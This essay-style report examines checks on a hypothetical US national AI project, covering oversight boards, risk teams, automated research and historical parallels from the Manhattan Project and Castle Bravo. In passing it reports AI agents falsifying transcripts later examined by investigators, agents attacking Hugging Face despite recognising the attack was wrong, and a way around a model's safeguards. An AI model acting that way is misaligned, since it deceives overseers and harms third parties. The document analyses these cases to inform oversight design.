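A board that nobody could dismiss might still make bad decisions, because it would depend on the project for its information. The people writing the safety case would often want to start the next stage. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes giving the board the same access to buildings, information and staff as the contractors who work on site. The nuclear safety board has a legal right of access to the sites it oversees, but Defense Daily's *Federal Safety Board Details Fears of Lost Access at Nuclear Weapons Sites* reports that an Energy Department order sharply limited the board's access to contractors.

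The audit team, the risk team and the dissent procedure would give the board other sources of information. At each checkpoint, the risk team would estimate the chance of each kind of catastrophe if the project went ahead. Its members would not decide which risks were worth taking, so they would have less reason to adjust their estimates to suit a decision. A 1983 report by America's National Research Council recommended distinguishing between estimating risks and managing them, but it did not recommend separate staff for each, because the two groups might stop talking to one another. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the stakes justify separate teams, which could meet every week.

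Hastings-Woodhouse would also separate the people who assess China's progress from the people building the AI, who might exaggerate that progress to justify working faster. This could matter as much as a separate risk team, because a project that overestimates its rival's progress will accept more risk from its own AI.

These four teams could still all make the same mistake if they relied on the same unreliable tests or records, so their checks would not be independent. OpenAI's agents, for example, falsified some of the transcripts that investigators later had to examine. The board would learn more if its own staff could test the models directly and choose which experiments to repeat.

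Hastings-Woodhouse wants the board to judge only technical safety and leave strategy to other officials. Ideally, this would stop it from approving a dangerous model merely because China might build one. But although the board could halt training, it could not negotiate the mutual halt that would make stopping less of a disadvantage. Only the country's political leaders could do that. If they didn't try while the board was blocking training, they would probably put more pressure on the board every month.

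### When AI does the research

All of these checks depend on people taking part in the research. Amodei's worry that a government with powerful AI would need fewer people's cooperation also applies inside a national project. If AI systems wrote the code, ran the experiments and interpreted the results, the project's leaders could do without most of its researchers and keep those who agreed with them. Fewer people would then be left to notice a danger, object to it or resign. The 1,224 employees who signed the July letter had some influence because their companies still needed people like them.

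Resignation is already a weak check on a large project. The Manhattan Project, for example, carried on after the physicist Joseph Rotblat left. A smaller staff could make each person more important for a while. If a project depended on ten people, two resignations might delay it more than 20 from a staff of 1,000. But the ten would lose some of this influence once AI could do their jobs too.

AI systems might also take over the job of objecting. Thousands of them could watch every training run at all hours, and they would have no careers to protect. But most of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that the attack was wrong and took part anyway. If a system kept objecting, developers could also retrain it to stop, and no whistleblower law would protect it. The project could reduce the risk of such retraining by giving the audit team its own monitoring systems, which the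 main developers could not retrain.

Human reviewers would also struggle to keep up. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that if AI made research 30 times faster, people might need to spend 30 times as many hours checking it. A project that had needed 100 reviewers would then need 3,000, while Aschenbrenner expects only a few hundred core researchers. If the pace only doubled, as in METR's best estimate for Anthropic, the project would need 200 reviewers. AI could help check the work, and people could examine samples, but both methods would miss some problems.

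Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants a hard limit on how much AI may speed up the project's research, and limits on AI systems' authority. The board would have to approve these limits before the project started relying on automated researchers. Leaders who had built those researchers to go faster would dislike the limits, and a limit set while AI gave only a small speed-up might seem unreasonable once AI could speed up research much more.

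### One project or several

Competing companies have a reason to weaken their own limits. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its required safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it. A single American project could set one threshold for pausing without the risk that a domestic competitor would ignore it, though China still might.

However, several companies might be better than a single project at noticing danger. Suppose five companies share a serious fault, and each independently has a 50% chance of spotting it and an 80% chance of stopping once warned. At least one company will spot the fault 97% of the time, but after a warning, all five will stop only about a third of the time. A single project with the same abilities would have a 50% chance of spotting the fault and an 80% chance of stopping if it did.

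Real companies use similar methods and tests, so five of them would not provide five independent chances to notice a problem. Having several companies does give employees more freedom to object, because a researcher who leaves one can join another. If the government had banned frontier work outside its own project, that researcher would have to leave the field. The government could also regulate private companies from outside, whereas the officials overseeing a national project would answer to the same president as the people running it.

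Barnett and Scher rate the risk of losing control just as high among lightly regulated companies as under a national project. They see an advantage in a national project's ability to impose safeguards centrally, but think private companies could also change course if they moved cautiously enough to notice the danger. They think a national project would make misuse much less likely, but war and a bad political order somewhat more likely.

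The government could also leave the companies separate and give one regulator the power to stop them all. A warning from any company could then lead the regulator to halt all the others. The three bills before Congress would create such a regulator, but would place it in a department whose secretary the President can dismiss at any time.

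## What past projects did when evidence turned against them

Nobody has tried Hastings-Woodhouse's checks on an AI project, but people running other dangerous projects have discovered reasons to stop. The Manhattan Project's scientists feared in 1942 that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. In 1944 they learned that Germany, which they were racing to beat, had no bomb. AI companies have since faced similar but smaller decisions.

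### Igniting the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, physicists led by Robert Oppenheimer were studying whether an atomic bomb could set off a much larger hydrogen bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, noticed that either bomb would create temperatures never before reached on Earth. The heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If their fusion released enough energy to heat the surrounding air, the reaction could spread across the world.

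Ord (2022) recounts in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that Oppenheimer told his superior, Arthur Compton, that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Not everyone in Oppenheimer's group took this possibility seriously, and further calculations soon convinced Teller and the others that it could not happen.

The best-known calculation is LA-602, a Los Alamos report that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller finished in August 1946. That was 13 months after the first test, so the report may not match the earlier reasoning exactly. LA-602 compares the energy that hot air would gain from fusion with the energy it would lose as radiation. The reaction could spread only if the gains exceeded the losses. Because air is transparent, most of the radiation would escape without heating anything nearby.

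The three physicists didn't know how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they deliberately exaggerated the danger by assuming that nuclei react whenever they collide. Even then, the energy losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin shrank as the air got hotter, until the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains, but no bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to that temperature. They still ended the report by calling further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

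Ord credits the scientists with checking whether the bomb could ignite the atmosphere, but he criticises how they did it. Wartime secrecy ruled out any outside review, and the scientists wanted their country to have the bomb. He suggests that one team could have made the strongest case against going ahead while another repeated the analysis independently. Public discussion came only after the first test. Bethe (1946), who had led theoretical physics at Los Alamos, examined the danger in a magazine article eight months later.

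The Manhattan Project physicists were worried about one specific mechanism, a bomb igniting the atmosphere, and they had a theory good enough to put limits on it. Nobody can yet do a similar calculation for whether an AI system will escape human control. In both cases, though, stopping one country's project would not remove the danger if a rival continued. If an American bomb could have ignited the atmosphere, a German one could have done so too.

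### Compton's limit

Compton is often said to have accepted at most a three-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The story comes from an interview he gave to the novelist Pearl Buck in 1959, and even the number is uncertain. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* reports that he approved the test after calculating odds slightly below one in three million, about a ninth of the supposed limit.

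The physicist H.C. Dudley revived the story in 1975 with the larger number. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* describes the dispute that followed, in which Bethe replied that ignition was impossible. LA-602 can't be the source of either figure, because it gives a ratio of losses to gains and no probability.

Compton seems to have thought that some risks were too great even in a war against Hitler. He said it was better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. That is more cautious than the position Katzke and Futerman attribute to a state that considers domination as bad as extinction. But Compton said this 14 years after the test, and he never had to act on it because the calculations supported going ahead. The episode is good evidence that the project would investigate a catastrophic risk, but very weak evidence that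 it would have stopped because of one.

A limit of three in a million also means little unless the calculation behind it is extremely reliable. If there were a 1% chance that the calculation contained a serious mistake, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it did, the risk would be at least one in 10,000, more than 30 times Compton's supposed limit. Ord thinks the chance of a major mistake should have been below 1%, but doubts that it was, because American weapons scientists later got a somewhat similar calculation badly wrong.

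### Castle Bravo

The later calculation was for Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954. The explosion was equivalent to 15 million tons of TNT (15 megatons). According to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, the bomb's designers had predicted five or six megatons. Fallout reached inhabited islands within hours.

Ord and Brookings both repeat the usual explanation that the designers overlooked a reaction. The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium, and the designers supposedly expected only lithium-6 to contribute much energy. But fast neutrons can also turn lithium-7 into tritium, a powerful fusion fuel.

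Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, say this explanation is false. It seems plausible because estimates of how readily lithium-7 produces tritium rose more than sixfold in the four months after the test. But when their laboratory, Los Alamos, simulated the explosion with modern software, it found that lithium-7 had contributed little. The Livermore laboratory independently got similar results. Bates and Chadwick suspect a different flaw, perhaps in how the original calculations treated materials under extreme conditions, and think the real cause may never be known.

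Ord's argument holds whether or not lithium explains the error. The designers knew more about fusion than the physicists of 1942 and had worked on the problem for longer, but their best estimate was still far too low. Seventy years later, nobody can say why, which is not reassuring.

The scientists running the Castle Bravo test had allowed for the possibility that the expected yield was wrong. *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), a history published by a US defence agency, found that they had asked for an estimate of the maximum yield as well as the likely one. Eleven days before the explosion, the designers told them that 15 megatons was possible but not expected. William Ogle, who led the scientific group, had already planned aircraft distances for an even larger explosion, which may have saved lives.

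These precautions did not protect the islanders, about 665 of whom received excessive doses of radiation. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that fallout would have reached the nearest inhabited islands even if the yield had been as predicted, because a seven-megaton test later in the series produced a cloud almost as large. Both men worked for organisations responsible for American nuclear weapons, so a conclusion that makes the yield error seem less important deserves a little caution. If they are right, the harm came from a different kind of error than the one the project had prepared for.

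The tests continued after Bravo, and three days later the next device was on a barge in Bravo's crater. The scientists cancelled two later explosions because Bravo's success had made one design obsolete and another test suggested that the second design wouldn't work, not because of the fallout. Alvin Graves, the scientific director, explained that the obsolete device might have produced the largest American explosion yet, and that there was no longer enough reason to set it off. The scientists had apparently accepted that danger while the device was still useful. A national AI project might likewise find it easy to give up a redundant model on safety grounds, but much harder to give up its best one.

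An AI project could copy Ogle's practice of planning for the worst plausible result instead of the most likely one. Before training a model, it could choose security and monitoring to suit the most capable system its forecasters thought might result. But Bravo's designers could calculate a maximum yield, while an AI project would have to rely on its forecasters' judgement.

### The German bomb that did not exist

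Many of the Manhattan Project's scientists joined because they feared Hitler would get the bomb first. In June 1942, Compton warned that Germany might be dropping atomic bombs by 1943. He had no intelligence reports to support this and assumed the Germans knew as much as the Americans.

That same year, Germany decided not to attempt a full-scale bomb programme, mainly because it looked too slow and expensive to matter in the war. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, later recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not promise that a chain reaction would stay under control. Ord quotes Speer as saying that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" at the thought of turning the Earth into a glowing star. Speer's account suggests that this risk was at most a secondary reason for the decision.

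The Americans were speeding up their bomb programme just as their rival dropped out. They spent about $15 million in the first three years and $1.8 billion in the next three.

Evidence that Germany was not close to an atomic bomb arrived gradually. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, agreed in January 1944 that a German atomic attack was unlikely, but would not treat the question as settled while the evidence could still have other explanations. That November, Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of a mission that followed Allied troops into Europe, concluded from captured documents and other evidence that Germany had no bomb and was not close to building one. Groves seems to have been fully convinced only in the spring of 1945, when the Allies had seized the German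 scientists and their materials.

The Manhattan Project started on a guess that Germany might be building an atomic bomb, but its leader, Leslie Groves, wanted near certainty before he would rule the threat out. An American AI project would find that certainty about China even harder to get, because it could not send troops to search Chinese data centres. If it applied Groves's standard, it could keep racing for years even if China wasn't racing.

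The discovery meant there was less to lose by stopping, which should have lowered the risk worth taking, though it gave no evidence about whether the bomb itself was safe. But by then the project had other purposes. The United States was still at war with Japan, and many people believed the bomb would save American lives. In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat also recalls Groves saying at a dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. A government might find new purposes for a national AI project just as easily, since AI would be useful to it even without a serious rival.

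Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had joined the project to deter Hitler, asked to leave in late 1944 and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. He was the only scientist who left because Germany had no bomb. He says the most common reason that colleagues who shared his concerns gave for staying was curiosity about whether the theory worked. Others hoped to end the war with Japan sooner or feared for their careers. He thought most scientists had no moral qualms and were content to let others decide how to use their work. Rotblat wrote this about 40 years later and may have misremembered some people's motives. However, none of these reasons is specific to nuclear physics.

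Rotblat's departure could not act as a warning to the others. When he asked to leave, the head of intelligence at Los Alamos produced a file and accused him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat easily disproved the accusation. The intelligence chief admitted that the file was worthless but still forbade him to discuss his reasons for leaving with anyone. The official story was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. In a secret AI project, a resignation over safety might also look like a personal matter to the people who remained.

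The project did drop one smaller line of work once the fear behind it faded. In 1943, some of its leading scientists worried that Germany might poison Allied food with radioactive material, and began to study such a weapon themselves. They stopped after further analysis suggested Germany was unlikely to try it. The work was still theoretical, so there were no factories to abandon and far fewer people had a stake in it. This is a reason to look for evidence about a rival before a project becomes large.

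The comparison with AI is imperfect because the Manhattan Project took place during a world war, which its leaders expected the bomb to shorten. A peacetime project would have less excuse to continue. On the other hand, a bomb does nothing until someone uses it, so the United States could finish one and still decide to leave it in storage. An AI project has to run its models to develop them, and some of the danger arises when it does.

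### What AI companies promised

AI companies can stop releasing models or stop developing them. A company that withholds a model can still use it to build the next one, so stopping a release mainly reduces the danger from customers and criminals and does much less to prevent loss of control. For example, the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased and were taking a test. A ban on releases would change almost nothing for a national project that planned to keep its best models secret anyway.

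Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, defined levels of capability and the safeguards each one required. According to the Centre for the Governance of AI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

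Other companies published similar frameworks. Hastings-Woodhouse found in 2025 that these generally named capabilities that would trigger a response, in some cases a halt to development. But the triggers were often vague, and outsiders can't hold a company to a promise if they can't tell when it applies. Anthropic had not specified which capabilities would put a model at its fourth safety level, although it expected to reach that level within two years. Elon Musk's company xAI had chosen its tests but had not said what scores would require action.

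Anthropic dropped its promise to pause without ever having said publicly that the promise required it to stop. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a third version of the policy that had contained the promise, saying the new version would keep what had worked and improve the rest. An executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

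This is a reasonable argument against stopping while others continue, but competition was just as foreseeable in 2023, and a promise to pause matters most when competitors make it hard to keep. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any AI company's safety promises worthless.

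The latest version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July. It contains recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap for the company's own safety work, rules for risk reports and outside reviews of them, and an appendix on commitments that relate to competitors. Reports and reviews can reveal a danger, as METR's criticisms of Anthropic did, but the company still decides whether to stop.

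There is no clear public case of a company halting development because its framework required it. The closest case is Anthropic, which postponed its next training run this autumn after dropping its promise to pause. A company may therefore slow down without a binding promise, but it can then choose how long to wait and what counts as ready. Anthropic's delay was a matter of weeks, and its other research continued.

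### The suspension of Fable 5

The American government has shown that it can stop a release within hours. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the company decided it could comply only by switching off both models for everyone, and did so that night.

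Fable was a version of Mythos with safeguards meant to block its most powerful hacking abilities. The letter did not explain the government's concern in detail, but officials told Anthropic that they had learned of a way around the safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method worked in only one specific case and could also be used to get similar help from models the government had not restricted, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It said that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

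The government first let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, then lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after the order. Anthropic offered to give the government early access to new models for testing, assign research teams to its concerns, and work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

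So the government acted quickly on a warning, but without a published threshold or a clear account of its evidence. Some people saw the order as punishment for Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon. An agreed scale would make the next decision easier to judge and might make it harder for officials to use safety as a pretext.

The order did not tell Anthropic to stop training models. It might have slowed research a little, because foreign employees could not use the two models, but Anthropic finished training three more between July and October. The former White House adviser Dean Ball suggested that people worried about extinction might welcome the order as a way to slow AI down. The order would have to last much longer, or cover training as well, to do that.

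It also matters that the government was stopping someone else's product. Officials lost little, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. A government would not need export controls to stop its own national project, but it would have much more to lose, because it would be interrupting its own programme and admitting that it had made a mistake.

### The request to pause cryptography research

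In the most recent case, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secure, and the companies told the government. In early December, the National Security Agency reportedly asked both companies to pause this research and to limit further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency (*NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*, Digg, December 2026).

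In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They did not announce a pause or say they would stop looking for more weaknesses.

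The agency did not ask for a complete halt either. A small group would have continued the work, overseen by an organisation that breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. A national project would do something close to this with all frontier AI, rather than in a single field. This might keep dangerous discoveries away from criminals, but a rival government could reasonably suspect that the United States was keeping them for its own use.

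The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies.

In 1939 Leo Szilard, who had thought of the nuclear chain reaction six years earlier, wanted to keep new results about it secret. Enrico Fermi disagreed but gave way when Szilard and Edward Teller outvoted him. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in France published anyway, and by the end of April Germany had begun a secret nuclear project.

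Szilard had more success with a later result, when he persuaded Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite would work in a reactor. The Germans had measured graphite wrongly and relied on heavy water instead, and the Allies repeatedly sabotaged their only supply of it. Ord thinks Fermi's silence probably helped keep the Germans on heavy water while American reactor work continued. But he also notes that Soviet scientists published accurate measurements in a prominent journal, and the Germans don't seem to have noticed.
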